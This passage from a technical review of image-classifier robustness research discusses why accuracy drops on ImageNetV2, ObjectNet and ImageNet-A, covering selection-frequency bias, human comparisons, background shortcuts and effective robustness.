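| Version | Choice of images | Average selection frequency | Top-1 change | Top-5 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same five-bin proportions as the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
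| Threshold0.7 | Random choice among images at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

Most papers use "ImageNetV2" to mean the first version. All three versions contain reviewed photographs from the same website, but average top-1 accuracy is about 14 points higher on the easiest than on the hardest. The gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the experiment is about as large, excluding AlexNet and two small networks designed to match it.

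The first row is puzzling. Accuracy clearly rises with selection frequency, and these workers selected the matched version's images slightly more often on average (0.73) than the original validation images (0.71). The matched version should therefore have been slightly easier, but models did almost 12 points worse on it.

### Three possible sources of the drop

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let *S* be the old test images and *D* the distribution they came from, and let *S*′ and *D*′ be the same for the new ones. If *A* stands for a model's accuracy, then

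*A*(*S*) − *A*(*S*′) = [*A*(*S*) − *A*(*D*)] + [*A*(*D*) − *A*(*D*′)] + [*A*(*D*′) − *A*(*S*′)]

The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, the amount by which tuning on the old images inflated the old score. The second is the *distribution gap*, the effect of any systematic difference between the distributions from which the old and new images were drawn. The third is the *generalization gap*, which reflects only random sampling error because nobody had tuned a model on the new images, and is too small to explain the drop.

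We cannot separate the other two gaps for a single model, because nobody can measure *A*(*D*). But they should behave differently across many models. Later models came after more years of tuning on the same validation images, so their adaptivity gaps should be larger. In the extreme case, accuracy on the old images would keep rising while accuracy on the new ones stayed the same. On a plot of new accuracy against old accuracy, the line through the models would have a slope well below 1.

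Recht and colleagues tested 67 models, from methods that predate deep networks to the best of 2018. Four of them show the pattern:

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.3% | 12.8 | 37 | 39 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |

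No model moved by more than five places in the ranking. The results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The 95% confidence interval for the slope was 1.07 to 1.19, so a model that was 10 points better than another on the old images was about 11 points better on the new ones. The improvements of the 2010s were therefore slightly larger on photographs that nobody had tuned to, whereas they should have been smaller if they had come from tuning to the validation images. Taori and colleagues later used lines of this kind as the baseline for *effective robustness*, which measures how far a model's accuracy under distribution shift exceeds the line's prediction.

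A second experiment also counted against overfitting. Recht and colleagues trained ResNet-50 five times, each time holding out a different 50,000 of the training images and training on the validation images instead. Top-5 accuracy was about 92.6% on the held-out images every time, compared with 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. So the validation images were not unusually easy for a network whose design researchers had tuned on them. But this evidence is weaker than the slope, because researchers also choose settings that work well on the training images.

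### How much the slope rules out

Recht and colleagues pointed out that tuning might have inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount, which would lower the whole line without changing its slope. Testing this would require images from the original collection kept hidden for years, and as far as they knew, none existed.

The slope also depends on the scale. Recht and colleagues described a simple model in which every image has a difficulty *τ*, every classifier has a skill *s*, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the classifier's accuracy is

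Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

After the inverse of Φ is applied, the classifiers' accuracies on two such test sets fall on a straight line, and their ranking stays the same. Recht and colleagues offered this as an illustration of how a harder test set could produce their results, not as the true explanation. The transformed line fit their data better than the simple formula did. It also fit the weakest method, which scored 21% on the old images and 15% on the new ones, while the simple formula would predict about 3% on the new ones.

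On this account, a harder test set is enough to push the ordinary slope above 1. Strong models score closer to 100% on the old images, which leaves less room for their scores to differ, and a harder test spreads the scores out again. If the new images were harder by a fixed amount, just enough to explain AlexNet's drop, PNASNet should have scored about 73.7%, but it scored 72.2%. Mild overfitting could explain that shortfall, but so could a wider spread of difficulty among the new images. The slope is therefore good evidence against heavy overfitting, but it can't rule out overfitting that accounts for a percentage point or two of accuracy.

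That left the distribution gap as the leading explanation for the accuracy drop. Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in the human annotation caused the gap, but they could not say what made the new images harder.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that matching the selection frequencies had made the new test set harder. They illustrated the problem with two piles of coins. Coins in pile A always land heads, and coins in pile B are fair. Someone who wants coins from pile B that match pile A flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that land heads each time. About one fair coin in a thousand passes. These coins have the same record as those in pile A, ten heads out of ten, but about half of any further flips would be tails. The first ten flips can't reveal the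 mistake, because they were used to select the coins.

A selection frequency based on ten workers also depends partly on which workers rated the picture. A Flickr picture with a measured frequency of 0.75 is more likely to be a mediocre one that got generous workers, because the Flickr pool contains many poor pictures. An ImageNet picture with the same measured frequency is more likely to be a good one that got strict workers, because earlier workers had already removed the poor pictures. Matching pictures by measured frequency therefore makes the new set harder than the old one, even though the measurement is right on average for each picture.

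Engstrom and colleagues worked out the size of this effect in a simplified case. They described the true selection frequencies with Beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, where Beta(*a*, *b*) has the mean *a* / (*a* + *b*). The Flickr pool follows Beta(*α*, *β*), and ImageNet follows Beta(*α* + 1, *β*), which is slightly higher. After *n* workers have judged each picture, the builder accepts Flickr pictures in such a way that the measured frequencies match ImageNet's. The true frequencies in the new set are then a mixture:

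*n* / (*n* + *α* + *β*) × Beta(*α* + 1, *β*) + (*α* + *β*) / (*n* + *α* + *β*) × Beta(*α*, *β*)

The first part is the distribution that the builder wanted, and the second is the raw Flickr pool. With ten workers and *α* = *β* = 2, 10/14 of the new set follows the ImageNet distribution, with a mean of 0.6, and 4/14 follows the raw pool, with a mean of 0.5. The mean selection frequency is therefore

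(10 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.5) / 14 = 0.571

where the builder intended 0.600.

The raw pool gets into the new set because of how the filter treats pictures with few votes. To match ImageNet exactly in this example, the builder would have to accept pictures in proportion to their true frequency *s*. Matching on the votes of ten workers instead means accepting a picture with *k* votes in proportion to *k* + 2. Since *k* averages 10*s*, a picture's chance of acceptance is proportional to 10*s* + 2, and the added 2 raises that chance equally for every picture, however poor. With 40 workers, the new set's mean true frequency rises to 0.591. In either case, the votes the builder used for matching would average exactly 0.600, so the new set would appear to match ImageNet.

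### The second measurement

To test whether this had happened to ImageNetV2, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image. Their grids mixed ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and other Flickr images, so the workers could not tell which was which. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the earlier votes, ImageNetV2's average had been 2 points higher than ImageNet's.

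Both averages were higher than before, probably because of stricter recruitment. Engstrom and colleagues paid more and accepted only workers whose past tasks had a high approval rate. (In an earlier survey that they cite, 16.4% of unscreened workers claimed to have had a fatal heart attack, compared with 0.4% of screened ones.) The change in recruitment makes the two measurements harder to compare, so they also looked for the bias in the original votes:

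- When they matched the images using five workers instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points. More noise should have this effect if noise is part of the cause.
- When they matched the images using five workers' votes and checked the result with the remaining votes, the average selection frequency was 0.71 by the first set of votes and 0.69 by the second.
- When they removed poor candidates from the Flickr pool before matching, the new set had almost the same measured selection frequency, but accuracy on it was about 3 points higher.

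The last result is particularly hard to explain without the bias, because the quality of the starting pool should have made little difference if matching had worked properly. But there were too few original votes to measure the bias, so the estimate of its size depends on the new votes.

### The corrected drop

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how accurate models would be if ImageNetV2 had the same true selection frequencies as the original. The simplest method gives more weight to images with high measured frequencies until the two sets match. With 40 workers per image, this cut the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Because the measured frequencies are noisy, some bias should remain. The jackknife, a standard statistical technique, estimates that bias by leaving out one worker at a time and recalculating. Correcting for this bias reduced the drop to 4.6 points. They also fitted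 smooth curves to the true selection frequencies and to the models' accuracy at each frequency, allowing for the noise in the votes. This gave a drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points, compared with 11.7 ± 1.0 before the correction.

The reduction in the accuracy drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points is the most reliable, since it requires no assumption about the shape of any curve. The final reduction of 2 points depends more on the statistical model, although Engstrom and colleagues report that changing the number of parameters made little difference.

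They also thought their correction might be too small. It ignores that some workers accept more pictures than others, whatever the pictures show. The original images had also satisfied two groups of workers, those of the original project and those of the later experiments, while the new images had satisfied only the later group. If the two groups had slightly different standards, the original images would be clearer examples of their categories in ways a single measurement could miss.

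The correction also changed the slope from 1.13 ± 0.05 in their data to 1.01 ± 0.09. Later models' gains still carried over in full to the new images, but were no longer clearly larger there. This removes one of the more surprising findings of Recht and colleagues, but it is not evidence of heavy overfitting. A little overfitting could still contribute to the remaining 3.6-point drop, as could real differences between the photographs.

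### Human accuracy on both test sets

The correction estimates how models would perform on a more faithful copy of ImageNet, but it doesn't establish whether ImageNetV2's extra difficulty excuses their errors. If people find the photographs easy, a model that misclassifies them still has a weakness, however the photographs were selected.

Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar, who created ImageNetV2, do not seem to have published a direct reply to Engstrom and colleagues, but all four took part in an experiment on the disputed accuracy drop. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared models with five trained people on 1,000 images each from ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

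The researchers first changed the scoring so that naming an object in the picture other than the labeled one no longer counted as an error. Some categories also overlap, so an African elephant with tusks is both an "African elephant" and a "tusker". Three of the researchers reviewed the 182,597 different answers that 72 models had given for about 40,000 images and decided which were correct. *Multi-label accuracy* accepts any of an image's correct answers. Of the original validation images, 18.2% had more than one.

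The five labellers, who also wrote the paper, then practised on 3,000 other validation images. They had a 400-page guide to the categories and advice from a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. They labelled the 2,000 test images in random order over 28 days. AdvProp and FixRes were among the strongest networks of the time, and FixRes had trained on a billion Instagram images.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
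|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

FixRes and labeller D were almost equally accurate on the original images, but FixRes lost 5.9 points and D lost 0.9, so the small drops among people do not seem to be due only to their starting close to 100%. Memory is not a good explanation either. Labellers A, B and C had seen the test images at least six months earlier, while reviewing the models' answers, but D and E had not, and their drops were just as small. With only 1,000 images per set, any one person's true drop could be a couple of points larger than the table shows, but this is unlikely to be the case for all five.

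Shankar and colleagues concluded that a classifier can be equally accurate on both sets, since people are. Wrong or ambiguous labels therefore cannot explain all of the models' drop in accuracy, because they would have lowered the human scores too. The labellers had an advantage because they helped decide which answers were correct, but they had it on both sets.

The human result is compatible with the statistical objection. Crowd workers glancing through a grid accepted the new images less often than the old ones, while experts with a guide could name both equally well. Photographs of unusual terriers, for example, could easily produce both results. Engstrom and colleagues may therefore be right that ImageNetV2 is harder than its builders intended, even if Shankar and colleagues are also right that models cope with the extra difficulty worse than trained people do. The comparison also does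 not explain why the models fail or show how untrained people would do on the full 1,000-category task.

### Images with several correct labels

ResNet-50 lost 12.8 points by ordinary top-1 accuracy on the full test sets, but 8.4 points by multi-label accuracy on the samples. Roughly a third of its drop may therefore have come from correct answers that were marked wrong because they didn't match the image's single label.

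*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) relabelled ImageNetV2 and found two labels for 23.85% of the images and more than two for another 24.03%. Models consistently had higher top-1 accuracy on images with one label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) compared the two test sets and attributed a substantial part of the accuracy drop to the larger share of multi-label images in ImageNetV2, rather than to real failures by the models. That share depends on how readily annotators assign extra labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) notes that the original set also has faults, including some images with no correct label.

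This correction probably overlaps with the one for selection frequency, since a cluttered photograph may have several correct labels and also get fewer votes for any one of them. Adding the two would therefore be a mistake, although their sum would explain nearly all of ResNet-50's drop. The human comparison is another reason for caution, because the models still dropped by 5 to 8 points under multi-label marking, while people had almost no drop. Researchers would have to apply both corrections to the same images and models to find out how much of the drop remains.

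## Unusual views, backgrounds and hard photographs, 2019 to 2021

ImageNetV2 was designed to match ImageNet as closely as possible, but other researchers deliberately collected test photographs that differed from ImageNet's. In 2019, one group had people photograph household objects at unusual angles and in unusual rooms. ImageNet classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these photographs than on ImageNet. Another group searched the web for photographs that a standard classifier got wrong, and many other classifiers also scored close to zero on them. Both groups suspected that classifiers rely on shortcuts, such as an object's usual background.

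### ObjectNet

Photographs posted online usually show objects from good angles and in their normal places. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, tried to remove these biases by paying Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects at home. Each worker's phone displayed the name of an object but no example picture, since a picture might have influenced which chair or mug the worker chose. The system then randomly assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a camera position (above, to the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. An animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, showed how to turn the object. The box stayed on the camera screen while the worker aligned the object with it, usually to within about 20 degrees.

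The team started from 420 common household objects and dropped those that were rare, unsafe, private or hard to move, which left 313 categories. Almost 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 photographs. The team threw out nearly half of them, often because the worker had photographed a picture of the object on a screen. The final set has 50,000 images, as many as the ImageNet validation set, and 113 of its categories are also in ImageNet.

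ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the images to adjust any model's parameters. Each image has a one-pixel red border so that researchers can recognize it if it ends up in training data.

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to PNASNet, on the shared categories. Each network's top-1 and top-5 accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on the same categories in ImageNet. ResNet-152 had a top-1 accuracy of 29%. It scored 60% to 80% on plungers and safety pins but less than 5% on plates and French presses. Newer networks did better on both test sets, but the gap hardly changed. In a preliminary test, seven people scored about 95%.

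Barbu and colleagues attributed the drop to the random rooms, viewpoints and rotations. Most of the objects are unobstructed and near the centre of the picture, which should make ObjectNet easier than ImageNet in other respects. For each category, they separately ranked the rooms, viewpoints and rotations by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the results over all categories. Accuracy differed between the best and worst rooms by about 15 points, between viewpoints by 15 and between rotations by 20. When they kept only the better conditions, accuracy returned most of the way to its ImageNet level.

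This method exaggerates the differences between rooms, because one room will score highest by chance even if the room has no effect. A shared category has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. If the network's true accuracy were 29% in every room, chance alone would put the best room about 15 points above the worst. The effect is somewhat smaller when accuracy varies between categories, as it does here, but much of the reported difference between rooms could still be noise. Choosing the better conditions after seeing the scores exaggerates differences in the same way.

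Despite their own rule against training on ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of its images. Training on eight images per category raised accuracy on the shared categories from 29% to 39%, and training on 64 per category, about half the data, raised it to 50%. An earlier survey of 11 other datasets had found gains of about 37 percentage points from eight images per category. ObjectNet therefore seems hard to adapt to, though retraining only the last layer does not change the features that the rest of the network extracts.

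Neither experiment separates the effect of the random poses from the effects of other differences between home snapshots and Flickr photographs, such as dim light, a cheap phone camera or a messy room. The team could have checked for these other effects by having the same workers also photograph the objects in their usual places and positions.

### Cropping out the object

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, argued that part of the drop came from clutter. An ImageNet photograph typically shows one object close up, whereas an ObjectNet photograph often shows several objects in a room, so a network is more likely to name an object other than the labelled one. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared categories and ran networks on the contents of the boxes.

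He ran his own code on both the full and the cropped photographs and found that cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas, for example, rose from 27% to 70%. The gain was only 10 to 15 points over the accuracies that Barbu and colleagues had published, because his code gave lower scores than theirs on the full photographs. He thought they might have used test-time augmentation, which combines a network's predictions for several altered copies of an image.

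If cropping recovers 10 to 15 points of a 40-to-45-point drop, 25 to 35 points remain. Borji also considered a best case in which cropping would add 30 points to the published scores, but a gap of at least 15 points would still remain. The true gap may be larger, because he compared cropped ObjectNet images with uncropped ImageNet ones, and cropping might have raised the ImageNet scores too.

Cropping removes other objects and most of the background, and it also enlarges the object, so the gain does not show which of these factors had caused the errors. In a smaller experiment, Borji trained and tested networks on the same kind of picture, using ten categories from another photograph collection. Accuracy was 66.9% with whole scenes, 78.0% with objects cropped to a box, and 80.3% with objects cut out along their outlines and placed on a dark background. Whole scenes were therefore harder even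 for a network trained on them. With only 300 test images, the difference between the other two scores could be due to chance.

Borji also found wrong labels, objects hidden by the hand holding them, and categories that are easy to confuse, such as "envelope" and "letter". Barbu and colleagues had told their checkers to reject a picture only if it clearly broke the rules, so that the set would not favour easy pictures. This probably let some nearly unrecognizable ones through. Their figure of 95% accuracy for people came from asking which objects were present in a scene, so it is not directly comparable with the networks' scores. Borji did not measure human accuracy, but concluded from his own inspection that many of the pictures are hard for people. He still considered ObjectNet a useful test.

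### The shortcut account

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), several of whom had worked on the cue-conflict experiment, describe texture bias as one case of a broader problem. They argue that networks learn shortcuts because training rewards any cue that helps predict the labels, even one that fails under other conditions. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network can label most of them correctly by detecting grass.

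They illustrated this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures:

- go by the shape
- count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller
- go by the position

The network did very well on new pictures of stars and moons made in the same way as its training pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so it had learned to use position. The earlier test could not have shown this, because shape, position and pixel count all give the right answer on pictures from the same source. To detect a network that counts pixels, they would have had to vary the sizes of the shapes instead.

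The same thing happens outside toy examples. One network seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that larger datasets would solve the problem, because many shortcuts come from real regularities, such as cows usually standing on grass, that larger datasets would also contain.

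The shortcut account is hard to refute with failures alone, because any cue that works in training and fails elsewhere counts as a shortcut. People also have to decide which rule was intended, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Backgrounds can be useful too, and people react faster to an object in its expected setting. To test the account properly, researchers have to name a cue in advance and then change only that cue.

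### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran such a test on backgrounds. They grouped some ImageNet categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures each. They used a program to cut out the object in each picture, then pasted it onto a background from another picture.

Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could confuse a network by themselves. Xiao and colleagues therefore made two versions of the pasted pictures. One took the new background from a picture of the same class, so an insect might move from one leaf to another, and the other took it from a picture of a class chosen at random. Both versions have the same flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

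The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, where guessing would get 11%.

| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

For the network trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy fell by 14 points when the object moved to a background from its own class, and by another 6 when the background came from a random class. Without the same-class version, the background would have seemed to account for all 20 points. Across the architectures tested, the background effect, which is the difference in accuracy between the two versions, was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes.

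Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the ImageNet networks depended less on backgrounds. Having to tell 1,000 categories apart might force a network to rely on the object, since two breeds of dog may stand on the same lawn, but training on finer categories reduced the background effect by only 2.3 points. Training on more pictures of the same classes hardly changed the effect.

For 87.5% of the objects, they could also find at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead. This is a worst case, chosen from many backgrounds, and few photographs outside a laboratory would come close to it. They also estimated that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures, counting those it classified correctly in the original but got wrong when the object was on a random background. Some of those failures must have come from rough edges around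 the pasted object or a misleading new background, so the 35% is probably too high.

A network trained on pictures with random backgrounds was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such pictures than one trained on the originals, but somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs. This would be expected if the background is a useful cue that sometimes misleads. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were also better at identifying the class from the background alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background was wrong, so progress on ImageNet had not come mainly from better use of backgrounds.

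These experiments are good evidence that ImageNet classifiers use backgrounds as a shortcut. But the effect of 6 to 14 points is much smaller than the drop on ObjectNet, so unusual backgrounds probably explain only part of ObjectNet's difficulty. The comparison is rough, because choosing among nine broad classes is easier than ObjectNet's task.

Researchers still use cut-out objects to study the effect of context. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places them on plain black, plain white or random-noise backgrounds. CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs grouped by background, extends the study of background effects to models trained on web-scale data.

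### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected photographs that a classifier got wrong, whatever the reason. They chose 200 ImageNet categories that should be easy to tell apart, because mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is a worse error than mixing up two breeds of terrier. They downloaded photographs of these categories from Flickr, the nature website iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and filtered them with two ResNet-50 networks.

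Each network classified ten different crops of every photograph. If either network got any crop right, or gave the correct category more than 15% probability, the team discarded the photograph. The team also kept at most 15 photographs for each type of confusion, such as a Persian cat classified as a lynx. Graduate students who had memorized the categories then picked out clear photographs that fitted only one category. For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs. Discarding those the networks recognized left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80.

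The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students classified about 90% of the photographs correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard ImageNet pictures of the same categories. The table gives the accuracy of several networks on ImageNet-A.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
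| ResNet-50, with stylized images added | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, with the best augmentation tested (CutMix) | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on about 14 million images | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 with redesigned blocks (Res2Net) | 14.6% |
| ResNet-152 with redesigned blocks (Res2Net) | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a network without convolutions | 28.2% |

CutMix pastes part of one training image into another. Stylized images had helped considerably with ImageNet-C but made almost no difference here. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that a better architecture could help more than augmentation or ten times as much training data.

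Hendrycks and colleagues also described some typical errors after looking through tens of thousands of candidate images. Networks seemed to associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and wood with nails, which fits the shortcut account. Other errors had no obvious explanation. For different pictures of a swimming alligator, the classifier's answers included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. These are impressions from looking at the pictures, and they did not test them by changing the suspected cues.

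### The knee in the curve

Taori and colleagues plotted the accuracy of many models on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 categories. The plot bends sharply at the level of ResNet-50, and they call this bend a knee. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Test sets made without this filtering cause a smaller drop at first, but later models close the gap slowly.

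A simple calculation shows why filtering would produce a knee. Suppose the filtering network classifies a share *a* of a large pool of photographs correctly, and the builders keep only its errors. Its own accuracy on what is left is zero. Now suppose a better network classifies a share *b* of the original pool correctly, including every photograph that the filtering network got right. Its accuracy on the filtered set is then

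(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 90%, a network that scores 91% on the pool scores 10% on the filtered set, and one that scores 92% scores 20%. Each extra point on the pool adds 10 points on the filtered set, because all of the improvement is on the tenth of the pictures that the builders kept. A real network would also make some new errors, which lower its score on the pool but not on the filtered set, so the curve can be even steeper. A network weaker than the filtering one scores low on the filtered set if it makes mostly the same errors and some more of its own.

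ImageNet-A's photographs come from different websites than ImageNet's, and the team selected them further by hand, so the formula explains the shape of the curve better than its exact slope. Even so, ResNet-50's near-zero accuracy is mostly a result of the selection, and is weak evidence of how often it would fail on new photographs from the same websites. Large gains for other architectures are also less impressive than they look, because a network may gain many points by being slightly more accurate than ResNet-50, or only by making different errors.

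Taori and colleagues pointed out that the same thing had happened with language models on SWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning about text. Its builders had also filtered the questions against existing models. When it came out, the best model got 59% right and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, got 86%. Taori and colleagues took both cases as evidence that this kind of filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the models of the time.

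Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish ImageNet-A from filtered datasets in language research, which usually remove only the easiest questions and leave ones that may not be hard even for weaker models. ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest photographs, and these were hard for every type of network they tested, including DeiT, which works quite differently from ResNet-50. Their argument is fair, because filtering explains why ResNet-50 scores so low but not why DeiT-base, which was not used in the filtering, was still about 60 points behind people. ImageNet-A therefore exposes weaknesses that many networks share, even if its scores exaggerate the progress from one network to the next.

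### Controlled changes and collected failures

Geirhos and colleagues recommended both test sets, ObjectNet for its scientific controls and ImageNet-A for its worst cases. They also wrote that most current models should struggle on a good test. ObjectNet met this condition even though no model was used to select its photographs. Accuracy on ObjectNet rises steadily with accuracy on ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues found no sharp bend in this trend. ObjectNet is therefore better suited than ImageNet-A to comparing models over several years, although models trained on web-scale data later scored much higher on both sets.

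Controlled changes make it easier to find causes of failure, but only the kinds of causes that the dataset's builders thought of. Barbu and colleagues varied rooms, viewpoints and rotations, but another researcher pointed out the clutter in their photographs. They also needed thousands of workers and could include only objects that people can safely pick up at home. Swapping backgrounds by computer avoids both limits, but the pictures no longer look natural.

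Collecting failures requires no theory of their cause, so it can turn up errors nobody would have thought to test for, such as the alligator classified as a squirrel. It can't establish the cause of an error or how common such errors are. Researchers could use the two methods in turn. For example, if hummingbird feeders seem to make classifiers predict "hummingbird" when no bird is present, researchers could photograph the same feeders with and without a bird and count the errors.

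## Separating robustness from accuracy, 2020 to 2026

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, so a training method that raises accuracy on one of these test sets may have made the network more robust or only better at classifying images in general. Taori and colleagues proposed to tell the two apart by comparing a network's accuracy on the shifted test set with what its ImageNet accuracy predicts. They did this for 204 models in 2020 and found that most methods for improving robustness had barely helped with unaltered photographs. The comparison works only where ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on the shifted test set. Researchers have since proposed explanations for why it often does, and have found several exceptions.

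### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues start from a baseline, *β*, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with a given in-distribution accuracy. They fit it to standard models, meaning models trained only on the 1,000-category ImageNet set and without any technique meant to increase robustness. *Effective robustness* is the difference between a model's actual shifted accuracy and the baseline:

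effective robustness = shifted accuracy − *β*(in-distribution accuracy)

On a plot of shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, this is the model's height above the fitted line. *Relative robustness* compares a model with the same model before someone applied the technique:

relative robustness = shifted accuracy with the technique − shifted accuracy without it

A useful technique should have both effective and relative robustness above zero. Suppose a network scores 80% on ImageNet and 68% on ImageNetV2, and the baseline is the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their 67 models, 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2. If a technique changes the scores to 70% and 60%, its effective robustness is +2.5, because the line predicts 57.5% on ImageNetV2. But its relative robustness is −8, and anyone who needs to classify the ImageNetV2 photographs would do better without it. If another technique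 changes the scores to 84% and 73%, its relative robustness is +5, but its effective robustness is about zero, so any other way of gaining four points on ImageNet would probably have worked as well.

Taori and colleagues fit their baseline on a logit scale, which replaces each accuracy *p* with ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), stretching differences near 0% and 100%. A line on this scale always predicts an accuracy between 0% and 100%, whereas the ImageNetV2 line in ordinary percentages predicts −9% for a model that scores 10% on ImageNet. Over the accuracy range of most of the networks, the two kinds of line give similar predictions.

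### Whether larger models are more robust

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In the table, models C and D are hypothetical, and D is a larger version of C. The baseline is again the ImageNetV2 line in ordinary percentages.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| ImageNetV2 accuracy | 46% | 68% |
| Accuracy gap | 14 points | 12 points |
| Share of accuracy kept | 77% | 85% |
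| Baseline | 46.4% | 68.6% |
| Effective robustness | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The larger model loses less accuracy under the shift and keeps a greater share of its original accuracy, so it is more robust by either measure. Its effective robustness is nearly the same as the smaller model's, because each is about as accurate on the shifted data as an ordinary model with the same original accuracy would be. Recht and colleagues had measured the drop in accuracy when they described the smaller drops of better models as improved robustness. Taori and colleagues used the same pattern as their baseline, so a model that follows it has zero effective robustness.

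D is a better choice than C on any of these measures, because it is more accurate on both test sets. The measures differ on whether size contributes anything beyond accuracy. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test with image disturbances of gradually increasing strength, larger networks in the DeiT3 family lost less accuracy on the disturbed images. After a correction for in-distribution accuracy, however, the correlation between the number of parameters and shifted accuracy was −0.358, meaning that the larger networks did slightly worse than the smaller ones relative to their in-distribution accuracy. This result comes from a single family of networks, so the negative correlation may not hold for others.

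### The comparison of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested their 204 models, 78 of them standard, in 213 conditions. Most of the conditions were synthetic: 38 types of corruption at five severities, stylized images, and adversarial examples. The seven natural shifts were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, and four tests drawn from two collections of video frames. For each collection, one test used single frames, and the other counted an answer as correct only if the model also got up to 20 similar neighbouring frames right.

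The standard models followed the baseline closely on both ImageNetV2 (*r*² = 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit) and ObjectNet (0.95). Most robustness techniques left a model on or near the baseline. The table shows this with published results for several versions of ResNet-50. The third column gives average accuracy over the corruptions, and the last gives effective robustness on ImageNetV2 in percentage points.

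| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Corruptions | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.77 |
| Stylized images added | 74.6% | 47.9% | +0.55 |
| Two strong augmentation methods combined | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.4% | +0.53 |
| Blurred images only | 31.9% | 18.2% | +1.30 |
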